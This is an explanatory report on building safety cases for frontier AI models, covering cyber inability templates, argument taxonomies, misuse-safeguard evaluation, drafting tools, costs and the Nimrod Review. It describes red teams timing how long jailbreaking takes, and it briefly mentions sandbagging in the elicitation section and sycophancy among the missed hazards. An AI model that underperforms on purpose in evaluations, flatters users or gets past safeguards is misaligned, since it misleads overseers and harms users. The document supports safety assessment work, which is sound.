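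A military vehicle starts from a document that describes what the buyer needs it for, but a chatbot's users decide that for themselves. An AI company with a general-purpose model would therefore have trouble at the top of this structure, because it has no list of requirements that it could plausibly call complete. Goemans and colleagues avoid this problem by starting from the harm.

### Filling in the cyber template

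A developer using the cyber template looks for the easiest ways its model could help someone do serious damage, then tries to show that the model can't provide even that much help. In this template, a *risk model* is a combination of an attacker, a method and a target. The attackers come from a list of seven, ranging from a "non-technical novice", such as a disgruntled office worker, to a well-resourced state.

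Suppose a company wants to release Sandpiper, a language model for business letters and simple programming. The table shows the template's objective and the three levels of claims below it, filled in for Sandpiper. Plain text is slightly shortened from the template, and italics mark the facts the company supplied. The last column lists the judgements still to be made.

| Level | Completed claim | Judgement left to the company |
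|---|---|---|
| Objective | *Sandpiper* poses no unacceptable risk if deployed *as an online service for registered companies* | How much risk is acceptable |
| 1: areas of risk | *Sandpiper* poses no unacceptable cyber risk if deployed *in this way* | Whether cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control cover all the major dangers, and whether the risks are still acceptable when added together |
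| 2: conventional attacks | *Sandpiper* poses no unacceptable risk through conventional cyberattacks | Which techniques count as conventional |
| 2: novel attacks | *Sandpiper* poses no unacceptable risk through novel cyberattacks, because *two analysts check for misuse every weekday*, *the head of safety revises the case if they find a new kind of attack*, and *staff can shut down the service within an hour* | Whether the analysts would notice in time, and whether managers would really shut down a profitable product |
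| 3: a ready-made risk model | *Sandpiper* cannot uplift a technical non-expert in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure | Whether this is among the easiest routes to serious harm |
| 3: a risk model the company added | *Sandpiper* cannot uplift *a non-technical novice* in *a spear phishing campaign* against *a soft target* | Which other combinations to include |

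The company had to write very little. The template also supplied definitions that would have taken a lot of argument to agree on from scratch. A technical non-expert is someone, such as a data analyst, who has little or no knowledge of cybersecurity and can spend up to $1,000 and several weeks. To "uplift" this person means to raise their performance to that of a more capable type of attacker, the first of which is a "cybersecurity apprentice" with one to three years of professional experience.

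The company should read the definitions carefully before accepting them. If Sandpiper made a data analyst twice as fast but still less skilled than an apprentice, this would not count as uplift, although a thousand faster analysts might do a lot of harm. Goemans and colleagues recognise the problem and call for further work on attacks that AI makes larger or more frequent.

Another problem is the side-claim at level 2 that conventional and novel attacks together cover every possible attack. Goemans and colleagues treat it as true by logic and require no evidence for it. But they define conventional attacks as those using well-understood techniques that are currently observed, and novel attacks as those using speculative AI capabilities and unknown methods. An attack using a technique that researchers have demonstrated in a laboratory, but no criminal has used, seems to fit neither definition.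 The company could fix this by defining a novel attack as any attack that isn't conventional.

Filling in a blank can also expose a weakness in the company's plans. Sandpiper's staff can shut down the service within an hour, but the analysts work only on weekdays, so an attack that began on Friday night might continue until Monday. The claim about novel attacks depends entirely on noticing and responding to them, because the company can't test a model for methods that nobody has thought of. That claim would be much weaker if the company published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because it could not take back the copies.

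### From a risk model to a test score

The blanks lower down take more work. For the ready-made risk model in the table, the company has to choose *proxy tasks*, which are tests that stand in for a real attack. The template uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which a person or model must break into a practice system and find a hidden string of text. Separate sets cover finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them. These exercises are easy to mark because the person or model either finds the flag or doesn't.

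The company then needs a meaningful passing score. Ideally, it would base the score on an experiment measuring how data analysts and apprentices perform with only internet search to help them. In an invented example, analysts solve 4 of 40 tasks and apprentices solve 12. If analysts using Sandpiper solve 6, they still perform well below the apprentices, which supports the claim. The result would be much less convincing if the company had tested only five apprentices, or if its volunteers had tried less hard than a real criminal would. Goemans and colleagues accept expert estimates as an alternative, but say that an inability argument is less credible without reliable data from such experiments.

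A test with human volunteers isn't enough by itself, because an attacker with some programming skill could build an agent that uses the model without much human help. The template therefore allows several test setups, including fully automated ones, and requires the company to justify its choice.

The last part of the argument concerns *elicitation*, which means bringing out a model's full ability. A low score may only mean that the testers wrote poor prompts. To meet the strictest standard, they would give the model tools such as a web browser, train it further on examples of the task, and keep improving the set-up until extra effort brought little gain. They would also have to document the process and hand over transcripts for independent review. A model might in theory underperform on purpose (*sandbagging*). In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought that models at the time were very unlikely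 to be capable of this, and that it was less relevant to a case that deals only with misuse.

The template lists defeaters for these steps as well. A company under commercial pressure has an incentive to choose tasks that its model performs badly on, so Goemans and colleagues suggest outside checks on the selection. They also suggest a cautious threshold, with a wide margin between the model's score and the level that would cause concern, because a hostile state might have better training data than the company's testers and could get better performance from the model.

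Starting from the easiest attacks also has a weakness, because it assumes that a model which can't help with them is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere. An expert may get more out of a model than a beginner does. Someone who already knows how to attack a power station might need help with only one difficult piece of code, which the model could supply even if it was useless to a data analyst. To address this, a company would have to add risk models with stronger attackers, each with its own tasks, thresholds and tests.

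Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that their template is provisional. They express the risk threshold in words because they think a number would suggest more rigour than anyone can currently provide. They treat each claim as either true or false, although a real developer would be more confident in some than in others. They think the hardest question is when to stop looking for risk models, since an analyst can never be sure of having found every relevant one.

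### Parts for other kinds of argument

The cyber template suits one kind of danger and one kind of argument. Lee and colleagues, mostly at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, tried to provide something more general. They reviewed 112 studies and sorted the contents into types of claim, argument and evidence that a developer can combine into a safety case.

Claims fall into three groups. An *assertion-based* claim states that the system is safe, either outright or compared with something else. A *constrained* claim limits this to certain conditions, for example that the system handles only text from internal sources. A *capability-limited* claim states that the system is safe because it can't do something, such as connect to the internet. The arguments that support these claims come in six types:

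| Type of argument | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrative | Several layers of protection each do their job | If an automatic filter fails, a human reviewer can catch the problem |
| Comparative | The system is no worse than an accepted alternative | It misclassifies no more items than human staff do |
| Risk-based | The estimated risk is below a limit, or the developer follows a recognised risk framework | The risk score is 0.18 and the limit is 0.25 |
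| Causal | The developer found the cause of a failure and removed it | Crashes came from a memory fault, which engineers repaired |
| Capability-oriented | The system lacks a dangerous ability, or controls keep it from using one | The system can't exceed the permissions its designers gave it |
| Normative | The developer follows an accepted standard | The system complies with a published safety framework |

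Evidence falls into seven types, including test results, expert opinion, mathematical proofs and records from everyday use. The categories overlap on purpose. For instance, following a framework counts as both a risk-based and a normative argument. Classifying an argument correctly doesn't make it convincing. A developer that reports a risk score of 0.18 against a limit of 0.25 still has to explain how it arrived at the score and why the limit is 0.25.

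Lee and colleagues designed their template to address faults they found in the literature. Many studies claimed that a system was no worse than some baseline without establishing whether the baseline was safe. Others cited test results without stating how recent or independent they were, and at most a tenth of the studies connected their claims to monitoring after release. The template therefore has blanks for the comparison or threshold, the quality of the evidence, and the events that should trigger an update.

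They also provide four patterns for situations that are common in AI: dangers discovered only through testing, systems that change constantly, thresholds that may conflict, and tasks with no correct answer. Lee and colleagues try out the last pattern on a system for evaluating government tenders.

Normally, two officials score each bid separately and then reconcile their scores. The pilot system replaced one of them with OpenAI's GPT-4o, prompted with the bid and the scoring rules. The researchers did not train it on past decisions, since that would have made its scores match the officials' scores for the wrong reason. Bids have no true score, so the researchers could not measure how often the model was right.

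The pattern's top claim is that system X is at least as safe as comparator Z for task Y. Here X is an official working with the AI, Z is two officials, and Y is evaluating tenders. Lee and colleagues had both pairs assess 200 synthetic tenders. The pair of officials was inconsistent in 3.0% of cases, and the official-AI pair in 2.8%. Lee and colleagues conclude that the government can safely adopt the system alongside the existing process or to replace part of it.

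The numbers only weakly support that conclusion. On 200 tenders, a difference of 0.2 percentage points is less than half a tender, so the two results are practically the same. The researchers also set a limit of 5%. Their pattern applies such a limit to the difference between the two processes, but in the case study they compare it with the 2.8% itself. If the permitted difference were 5 percentage points, an inconsistency rate of 8% would pass, which is more than two and a half times the officials' rate.

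The evidence that the rate is below 5% is weaker than it looks. If each tender produced a single yes-or-no result, a rough 95% confidence interval around 2.8% would run from about 1% to 6%, which includes the 5% limit. The interval might be narrower if each tender produced several scores, but Lee and colleagues don't explain how they counted.

A more basic problem is that agreement between the AI and the official doesn't establish safety, since they could agree because both favour well-known suppliers. The completed claim is that the process is "safe, fair, and reliable". The researchers list nine aspects of risk, including security, privacy and fairness, but report a figure only for inconsistency. The case study shows that the template can be filled in for a real kind of government work, but also that a claim can end up much broader than its evidence, even when the people filling in the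 template know it well.

### When the inability argument fails

Once a model crosses its red lines, the developer can no longer argue that it is safe because it lacks dangerous capabilities. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) starts with such a model, which could give meaningful help with an attack if it had no safeguards.

On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its GPT-6 Astra model met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. With suitable tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person directing each step. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level. OpenAI released it two days later with stronger protections against harmful cyber actions, according to the company's *Safety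 overview* (2026).

If Sandpiper's developer had a model like that, the claim about the data analyst would be false. It would probably have become false much earlier, since an apprentice with a year's experience is a far lower threshold than OpenAI's Critical threshold. Adding safeguards wouldn't make the claim true, because it concerns what the model can do without them.

The failure affects one branch of the safety case. A model that is dangerous in cybersecurity might still be unable to help anyone make a biological weapon, in which case the developer could keep the inability argument for that risk. Some of the old cyber work also remains useful, because the risk models still describe the attackers the safeguards have to stop, and the test results show how much harm the model could do if the safeguards failed.

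### The template for safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute has published a template for evaluating safeguards against misuse, along with a paper that explains the reasoning, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* summarises the process in five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve. A company policy that forbids users to carry out cyberattacks with the model becomes a requirement that the safeguards must prevent them from doing so. The developer should also name the attackers it has in mind and any assumptions.
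2. Describe the safeguards. Some stop a user from getting harmful answers, some keep dangerous users out altogether, and others make sure that the protections go on working.
3. Gather evidence that they are sufficient, for example by paying outsiders to try to break them.
4. Plan regular reassessments, because people keep inventing new jailbreaks.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough, and write down why.

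Unlike the cyber template, this one consists of questions, and the institute calls it "lightweight". A developer that answers them all will have a well-organised file of evidence, but it still has to construct the argument in the fifth step.

The steps also don't cover everything a developer might do to protect a model like Astra. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) describes checks that may interrupt a suspicious task, sometimes by mistake, and limits on who can use certain features. Both would fit into the second step. But Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) also mentions encrypted checkpoints (saved copies of the model). Encryption guards mainly against theft, which the institute's template doesn't cover, so OpenAI would need a separate argument for it.

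Clymer and colleagues, some of whom work at the institute, supply the missing argument for an imaginary AI assistant. Their top claim is that the assistant does not increase a certain kind of risk above a threshold, T. It depends on three further claims:

- The assistant poses no such risk except by helping novices to cause harm in one particular way.
- As long as the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its own procedures, that help will not push the risk above T.
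- The safeguards will stay in place and keep working.

Most of the work goes into the claim about help for novices. The developer hires a *red team*, people who try to get past the safeguards, and gives them a set of harmful requests. It records how long each member takes to get useful answers. Some safeguards are easier to test separately. For example, if the developer banned red-team members' accounts during the test, the members would spend more time opening new accounts and less time looking for jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues suggest telling members when they would have lost an account, then adding the time a separate team needed to get a new one to their recorded time.

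The developer then estimates whether the delay would put attackers off. Suppose that 100 novices a year are each willing to spend three months on an attack. Without the assistant, one in 1,000 would succeed in that time. With an unprotected assistant, one in 50 would succeed, and with a protected one, one in 300, because novices would waste most of the three months on jailbreaks. The expected number of successful attacks is 0.1 a year without the assistant, 2 with the unprotected version and about 0.33 with the protected one. The protected assistant therefore adds about 0.23 attacks a year, which the developer multiplies by the average harm and compares with T.

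These numbers are also invented. A real developer would have to base them on capability tests, red-team results and expert judgement. For biological misuse, at least, there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective, according to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI.

The red team keeps working after release, and the developer has to repair the safeguards or restrict access before the estimated risk passes T. As a placeholder, Clymer and colleagues assume this takes one month, so the developer must also forecast the risk at least a month ahead.

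## How much work templates and drafting software save

A template mainly reduces S, the structuring term in the cost model. The other costs change less, and one of them usually goes up.

Record-keeping (R) hardly changes. A developer might skip a few records that the argument doesn't need, or find that the template requires some that nobody kept. Review (V) could get somewhat faster, because a reviewer who knows the template can concentrate on the filled-in blanks and the side-claims. A reviewer who is new to it has to judge the template as well as the case. Set-up work (F) normally increases, since the developer has to choose a template, learn it and adapt it.

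A template also shortens only part of the work of structuring a safety case. Fixed wording could have prevented the Large Hadron Collider team's trouble with vocabulary, but it could not have saved the two weeks the team spent collecting and studying documents.

### When a template pays for itself

Suppose a template costs *a* person-days to build or adapt, and saves a share σ of the structuring in each case. One case then saves σS, and N cases save NσS, so the template pays for itself once

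NσS > a, or equivalently N > a / (σS).

Suppose S is still 90 person-days, σ is 0.4 and *a* is 60, all invented figures. Each case saves 36 person-days, so the developer is 24 person-days worse off after one case and 12 better off after two. The table adds these figures to the earlier totals.

| Cases written | Total without the template | Total with the template | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 270 person-days | 294 person-days | 9% more |
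| 2 | 420 | 408 | 3% less |
| 3 | 570 | 522 | 8% less |
| 10 | 1,620 | 1,320 | 19% less |

At these values, the saving cannot exceed 24%, however many cases the developer writes, because 36 days is 24% of the 150 days that each case takes after set-up. Even if a template eliminated all the structuring work, records and review would still take 60 of the 150 days.

The result depends heavily on σ. The template yields a net time saving from the third case if σ is 0.3, but only from the seventh if σ is 0.1. To do so on the first case, it would have to save more than two-thirds of the structuring work. Reducing the upfront work, *a*, is probably easier. If someone else has already built the template and the developer spends only 20 days reading and adapting it, the net saving is 16 days on the first case.

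The formula also holds only if the template stays usable. If a company spent 60 days adapting the cyber template, used it once, and then trained a model that crossed the red lines, it would have a net loss of 24 days. AI developers should probably be more cautious than railway operators about spending time on templates, because railway systems change slowly enough for a template to last through many cases.

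Patterns are easier to justify because a writer can use the same one many times within a single case. For example, one pattern could pair the claim that a report shows a certain result with the claim that the report is trustworthy. If a good version took three days to write and saved a quarter of a day per use, it would save time overall from the thirteenth use. The collider argument had 70 items of evidence, so using the pattern for all of them would have saved about 14 days, after subtracting the time spent writing it.

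### What is known about patterns

A realistic value for σ is hard to find. *Towards Understanding and Applying Security Assurance Cases for Automotive Systems* (2024) states that patterns can save the people who write security cases "a lot of time and effort", which is plausible but gives a planner no number to use in the formula. It identifies ten studies of patterns for security cases. In six of them the researchers created their own patterns, and only two mainly describe using patterns. That count excludes studies that borrowed patterns from safety engineering, so it may understate how common reuse is.

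Researchers in Japan have tested patterns by experiment. *An Experiment on Dependability Case Development based on Argumentation Patterns* (2013) was motivated by the lack of clear descriptions of existing patterns for breaking down an argument. In *An Evaluation of Argument Patterns Based on Data Flow*, Yamamoto (2014) drew on the recurring difficulties he had seen when teaching engineers to write assurance cases. He based his patterns on data flow diagrams, which show how information moves through a system, and evaluated them on a smart card application. Both experiments are relevant to σ, but even a large saving on a smart card would be weak evidence about a chatbot, because a smart card has a fairly definite job and a diagram to start from. Patterns may also help beginners more than experienced writers, who already know the usual structures.

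Finding a suitable pattern also takes time. *Assurance Case Patterns On-line Catalogue* (Szczygielska and Jarzębowicz, 2017) reports that published patterns were scattered across sources and varied in notation and detail. Most existed only as figures in papers, so users had to enter them into a software tool one box at a time. The two researchers studied 31 sources closely, chose 45 patterns and entered them into NOR-STA, a web tool for assurance cases. The patterns contain more than 1,300 elements, or about 29 each, which gives some idea of how much copying the catalogue saves.

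An AI developer could use some of the 45 templates with few changes. One is an "At Least As Safe Argument", the same kind of comparison that Lee and colleagues made between two officials and an official working with an AI. Others, such as an argument that a program never responds dangerously late, deal with conventional software and would need much more adapting for a language model.

Szczygielska and Jarzębowicz tested the catalogue on an existing safety case for a patient-controlled pain relief pump. Researchers at Kansas State University had written the case as a generic example for manufacturers, and it had about 750 elements but no explicit patterns. One of the pair looked for places where patterns would fit, and the other reviewed the choices. They then pasted the patterns in and rearranged the argument around them. They found this feasible, though in several places they had to choose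 between patterns. To use one pattern, they also had to define the pump's intended use and surroundings, which the original had left implicit.

Those definitions improved the case but took extra work. A pattern that exposes gaps may therefore save little time or even add work, and a developer that counted only hours would rate it poorly. Szczygielska and Jarzębowicz point out that the exercise was also harder than normal use, because they had to restructure a finished argument without losing information. Someone writing a new argument could simply fill in the pattern.

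Opinions differ on how widely engineers use patterns. Szczygielska and Jarzębowicz write that practitioners in various industries have accepted patterns and use them widely. Habli and colleagues wrote four years later that people had reported very little reuse, particularly between organisations, mainly because few publish their experiences. Both could be right if companies reuse patterns internally and don't write about it. In that case, company timesheets may contain a good deal of evidence about σ.

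Interviews by Cheng and colleagues provide limited evidence from practice. One of the nine interviewees, a safety analyst with 25 years of experience, said he had benefited a lot from patterns. Four wanted the field to share more standards, patterns and real examples, which companies often keep to themselves because their systems are sensitive. These comments included no figures for hours or costs.

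### Assembling arguments from data

Software can go further than a catalogue by filling in the patterns itself. The best-developed example is AdvoCATE, a toolset that Ewen Denney and Ganesh Pai worked on at NASA's Ames Research Center. They explain in *Tool Support for Assurance Case Development* that authors using the existing tools mostly had to build arguments by hand, for instance by copying and pasting a pattern and then editing each box.

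AdvoCATE offers two ways to fill in a pattern. In the simpler one, the software asks the user for each missing value and inserts the completed pattern into the argument. *Safety Case Patterns* (Denney and Pai, 2015) shows this for the Swift, an unmanned aircraft. The argument that its autopilot software is correct rests partly on two similar claims, about control of the ailerons, which roll the aircraft, and of the elevator, which tilts its nose up or down. The user fills in the pattern for the ailerons, then follows the same procedure for the elevator.

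The other way is fully automatic and needs a table of data. Denney and Pai illustrate it with a pattern for requirements. Its top claim is that the system meets a certain requirement. The argument can support that claim by splitting the requirement into smaller ones, or by pointing to a verification method, such as a test, and its results. The steps are:

1. Engineers fill in a table with a column for each blank in the pattern. The rows record, for example, that requirement 1 splits into 1.1 and 1.2, and that two tests support 1.1.
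2. The software reads the table row by row and creates a box for each entry.
3. It adds the pattern's fixed text around the entries, repeating the text wherever the table lists several items.
4. It attaches each new branch to the claim that the branch supports.

Denney and Pai outline a proof that a complete table yields a well-formed argument, with no circular reasoning and no choices left open. The proof covers only the argument's form, so if an engineer records a failed test as passed, the software will still produce a well-formed argument that contains a false claim.

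Making the table also takes effort. Denney and Pai list algorithms for creating tables from source data as future work. If a project already keeps its requirements in a suitable table, the software can save most of the drawing and typing. Otherwise, some of the effort just shifts from drawing the diagram to making the table.

The Swift project automated part of an aircraft's safety case. *Automating the Generation of Heterogeneous Aviation Safety Cases* (2011) describes a first version, in which people wrote the upper part of the argument, about the whole aircraft, and software generated the lower part from a formal mathematical proof that the autopilot program has certain properties. In *Automating the Assembly of Aviation Safety Cases* (2014), Denney and Pai also joined the two parts automatically, but people still wrote the upper part by hand from the safety analysis. That part contains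 the judgements about what could go wrong with the aircraft. AI developers could not generate the lower part this way, because they have no formal proofs of how a large language model behaves.

Denney and Pai describe the saving in time and effort as a hypothesis in one work and as an anticipated benefit in the other. They compare drafting software to software that generates program code from a model of the system. The comparison seems reasonable, since in both cases an engineer works on a short description and the software fills in the repetitive detail.

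An AI developer could try this with the cyber template. Suppose the company behind Sandpiper, the invented language model, has 12 risk models to argue about. It makes a table with a row for each and six columns: attacker, method, target, task set, passing threshold and score. If each row produces a branch of 15 boxes, the 72 entries become an argument of 180 boxes. Writing those by hand would take about 33 person-days at the collider team's rate of five or six boxes per person-day.

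The software would save the company only part of the 33 days, because the collider team spent much of its time thinking. Somebody still has to explain why each threshold is right and why each set of tasks resembles a real attack. If that takes two days per risk model, 24 of the 33 days remain, and the software saves nine days, or 27%. A σ of 0.27 would be useful but is lower than the 0.4 in the break-even example. σ might be higher for updates, because when the company tests a new version of Sandpiper, it can replace the scores, run the software again, and concentrate on branches where a score has moved close to its threshold.

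Lee and colleagues propose something similar for AI systems in general. Their "AI Safety Case Builder" would import the results of risk assessments and tests and update the argument each time the developer changed or retested the system. A separate "Validator" would help regulators or outside auditors check that a case was complete and its evidence authentic. The proposal would save the most effort for a system that changes every few weeks, provided the developer can specify in advance which results require a person to review the argument again.

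### Large arguments and review

Faster drafting can create work for reviewers. When Cheng and colleagues asked interviewees to rate the difficulties of assurance cases, navigating a large case ranked highest, followed by managing change and the special skills that writing a case requires. Several complained that the available tools either handled large cases badly or suited only a narrow field. If software lets writers add boxes to an argument with little effort, they have less reason to keep it short, so reviewers may have more to read.

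Denney and Pai have a partial answer. When software fills in the pattern reliably, reviewers can check the short pattern's reasoning once instead of in every branch, then focus on the table entries and the evidence. For Sandpiper, they would check the logic of 15 boxes and then 12 sets of facts, which is much quicker than reading 180 boxes. This works only if the branches are alike. A threshold that makes sense for a novice attacker may be meaningless for a state, and a reviewer who trusts the pattern could miss that.

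The interviews give some evidence that tools can speed up review. Two interviewees who assessed systems for an American certifying agency said that cases made with commercial tools were usually easier to review. Those tools mainly help people draw and organise an argument, so the remark doesn't show that automatically written cases are easier to review. The manufacturers who bought the tools may also have been better organised to begin with.

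### Language models as writers and reviewers

Language models could remove the need for a table, since they can take ordinary reports as input. One method is to rewrite a pattern as formal rules and give them to the model with information about the system. A rule might require, for example, that every claim based on a test score have a side-claim about how realistic the test was. The model then fills in the pattern and returns a complete argument. This would suit AI developers, who have plenty of evaluation reports and transcripts but seldom keep requirements tables like those used in aircraft projects.

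Other researchers want models to do part of the review. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) covers automatic review of assurance cases written in Goal Structuring Notation. It cites a study of safety cases written by a language model for Baidu's Apollo self-driving system and an assessment of how well GPT-4 Turbo generates defeaters. OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo in 2023, so its accuracy is a poor guide to what current models can do.

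Researchers commonly test a drafting model by comparing its argument with a reference case that experts wrote for the same system. Agreement with the reference is convenient to measure but doesn't guarantee a good argument. If a draft says Sandpiper scored 6 against a threshold of 21, and the reference gives the threshold as 12, the draft would still get a high mark for similarity because only one number differs. A model that divides cyber risk by type of target, where the experts divided it by type of attacker, could make an equally sound argument and get a low mark. If the reference case is public, the model may also have seen it in training.

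Agreement is also a poor guide to the hours saved, because people have to check the draft. If a model drafts an argument of 500 boxes and 90% of them are right, the developer still has to check all 500, because nobody knows in advance which 50 are wrong. The following calculation uses invented figures, except for the collider team's rate for writing by hand, and assumes an eight-hour day.

| | If checking a box takes 10 minutes | If checking a box takes an hour |
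|---|---|---|
| Checking 500 boxes | 10 days | 62 days |
| Correcting 50 boxes, at an hour each | 6 days | 6 days |
| Total with the model | 16 days | 68 days |
| Writing 500 boxes by hand | 91 days | 91 days |
| Saving | 75 days | 23 days |

A checker may need only ten minutes to confirm that a box cites the right report, but an hour is more realistic if they have to open the report and decide whether it supports the claim. Raising the model's accuracy from 90% to 95% would save only about three more days in either column, whereas the time per check makes a difference of 52 days. A developer choosing a drafting tool should therefore care more about how quickly its staff can trace a sentence back to the evidence than about small differences in accuracy.

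The estimate overstates the work the model saves in one way, because an engineer who writes an argument by hand learns about the system and may need that knowledge later to answer reviewers. It also understates the savings, because a careful developer would have colleagues check a handwritten argument too, and the 91 days include only part of that work.

The search for defeaters needs a different measure. Suppose experts have found 20 good objections to a safety case, and a language model proposes 50, of which 14 match the experts' list. The model has found 70% of the known objections (its *recall*), and 28% of its proposals are on the list (its *precision*). The other 36 may include nonsense and repetition, but also real flaws that the experts missed, so somebody has to read them. At half an hour each, reviewing all 50 takes about three working days.

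Whether that saves time depends on how long the experts would need without the model. They might well need more than three days, since the collider team recorded 105 defeaters. But the search could be worth paying for even if it saved no time, because one objection that reveals a missing test before release may matter more than a week of an engineer's work. The six objections the model missed also matter, because a reviewer who relied on it alone would have overlooked them.

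### The shortage of evidence on cost-effectiveness

Making safety cases cheaper is a clear gain only if they are worth writing. Habli and colleagues warned in 2021 that little serious research had examined whether companies would improve safety more by spending the money and effort on something else. The main review they discuss, which Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill wrote for NASA in 2017, collected seven claims about the benefits of assurance cases, including that they are an efficient route to certification compared with other approaches. However, the review relied on published literature, little of it systematic, and on interviews in which people reported on their own practice.

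Habli and colleagues point out that most safety activities lack this kind of evidence, and they don't conclude from its absence that safety cases fail. They note that companies rarely publish their cases or share data. A direct comparison would mean running two kinds of safety work on the same system, which few managers would pay for. The researchers also doubt that one answer would fit every system. For example, they suggest that a clearer and more rigorous argument might do almost nothing for the well-understood software in an ordinary aircraft's brakes, but might reduce accidents for an aircraft that taxis by itself.

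Under a British Ministry of Defence scheme, the argument and evidence should be more extensive when the problem and the solution are less familiar. Both are unfamiliar in frontier AI, so S is likely to be large and there is more to save. But no one has a tested pattern for the new parts of the argument, so σ is likely to be lower than for a brake system.

Habli and colleagues ask researchers to distinguish case studies in a real industrial setting from those that only illustrate a method. An illustration can explain how a method works but gives no grounds for expecting the same result elsewhere. The pump exercise is an illustration, since two researchers reworked a generic example for a product that was not about to go on sale. The Swift project is closer to normal engineering, because NASA was developing the aircraft. But the people who used AdvoCATE on it had also built the tool, and they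 would know it far better than a new customer.

Measuring σ should be easier than measuring the value of safety cases, because researchers don't have to wait for accidents. They could give several teams the same evidence file for one AI model and ask each to write the same branch of the argument, half of them with a template and half without. If a branch took ten person-days without the template, a trial with eight teams would take at most about 80 person-days, unless the template slowed the teams down. Reviewers who did not know which teams had used the template would then grade the arguments and count the gaps, to check that any time saved had not made the arguments weaker.

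Eight teams might be too few, because people differ so much in experience. To reduce that problem, each team could write two branches, one with the template and one without, with half the teams starting with the template. Researchers would also have to count the hours spent learning the template and checking any text drafted by software. Otherwise they would overstate the benefit to a developer writing its first safety case.

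## How templates can produce weak safety cases

A template saves time because its writer has already done some of the thinking. If part of that thinking doesn't apply to the system in question and nobody notices, the safety case can be weak, even though the completed document may look much the same as a sound one.

### Copied text, missing hazards and selective evidence

The simplest fault is text copied without checking that it still fits. Suppose the safety case for Sandpiper, the invented language model, states that staff can shut down the service within an hour. A year later, the company lets a bank run its own copy of the model. The writer of the new safety case keeps the sentence because it was true before and a reviewer had accepted it, but the company can no longer shut down every copy.

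Templates can also cause writers to miss hazards, since writers tend to look for dangers under the headings they are given. The cyber template starts with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. Sandpiper might also flatter its users and encourage a confused person's false beliefs. Feakins and colleagues mention this tendency, called sycophancy, as a possible cause of psychological harm that some definitions of AI risk leave out. A company may have good reasons to exclude sycophancy from a case about catastrophes, but if the template has no place for it, the writers may never consider whether to include it. A customer who reads only the top claim might then assume that the case covers it.

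The third fault is looking only for evidence that fills the template's blanks. Suppose Sandpiper's testers used two sets of 40 hacking tasks, and apprentices solved 12 tasks in each. Data analysts using the model solved 6 tasks in one set and 14 in the other. The template has room for only one task set and its score, so the writer enters the 6. Everything in the case is true, but the reader never learns that the analysts outscored the apprentices on the other set, which contradicts the case.

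The UK Ministry of Defence's *MASSC*, a manual on safety cases for military aircraft, similarly warns that people asked for evidence before the argument is complete may just offer the documents they already have. The argument then rests on whatever evidence was available, whether or not it proves the top claim. The manual deliberately offers no template that a writer could fill in "with minimal critical analysis". It also tells organisations to be concerned when every safety case in a field starts to look the same, drawing on a 2008 article by Tim Kelly of the University of York.

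A mistake in a template can spread to every company that uses it. The claim that Feakins and colleagues criticise for lacking an argument comes from the cyber template, so a developer that copied that step would also copy the gap. But correcting a shared template once helps everyone who adopts the new version, which is harder to achieve with separately written cases.

### The Nimrod Review

On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod patrol aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who led an independent inquiry, concluded in the Nimrod Review (2009) that fuel had most likely overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and caught fire on a hot-air pipe. It was at least as likely as not that no part of the aircraft had failed.

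The danger therefore lay in the design, where a safety case should have revealed it. The Nimrod's safety case, completed in 2005, instead contained several errors about that part of the aircraft, which the UK Ministry of Defence manual describes:

| Claim in the safety case | Actual condition |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the area | The area had neither |
| The hot-air pipe was in use only while the engines were starting | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight, for extra air conditioning |
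| Insulation covered the pipe | The insulation had gaps, and some of it was in poor condition |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988 |

The contractor's baseline reports also left over 30% of the hazards unclassified and 40% of them open.

June 2026 guidance from the Office for Nuclear Regulation, which regulates Britain's nuclear sites, reproduces the Review's wider criticisms of safety cases. Some cases were long mainly to justify the consultants' invoices and to impress by their bulk, or "thud factor". Authors gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Cases written only for compliance tended to follow the same mechanical format, and secretaries at consultancies had prepared some of them. Audits tended to check the process rather than the substance.

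The Nimrod safety case cost more than £400,000 and took nearly four years to prepare, according to extracts from the Review in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, so it was not rushed. The Review blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because the fleet had flown for 30 years. The accident is therefore only indirect evidence against templates. People who think they already know the answer can write a bad case however much they spend, and a template would let them write it faster.

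The Review recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases", to focus attention on managing risk instead of assuming safety. In his speech *Zen and Safety Cases*, Haddon-Cave (2017) says he wanted them to be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and document-lite. According to the UK Military Aviation Authority's *5 Years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014), the government rejected the new name but accepted 80 of the Review's 84 recommendations, 18 of them only in principle.

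A shorter case could save about as much work as a template. If leaving out the detail about minor hazards cut a third of a company's 90 person-days of structuring, it would save 30 person-days, close to the 36 saved by the hypothetical template. Reviewers would also have less to read. People who know the system would still have to decide which hazards are minor, which is easier when the company writes the case in-house.

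### Starting from the conclusion

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, uses the term "safety case" only for an argument for why a system is safe. She sees a danger in setting out to argue for safety. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists confirmation bias, the tendency to seek evidence for a conclusion already chosen, among her main objections. She also objects to assurance done after the design is finished.

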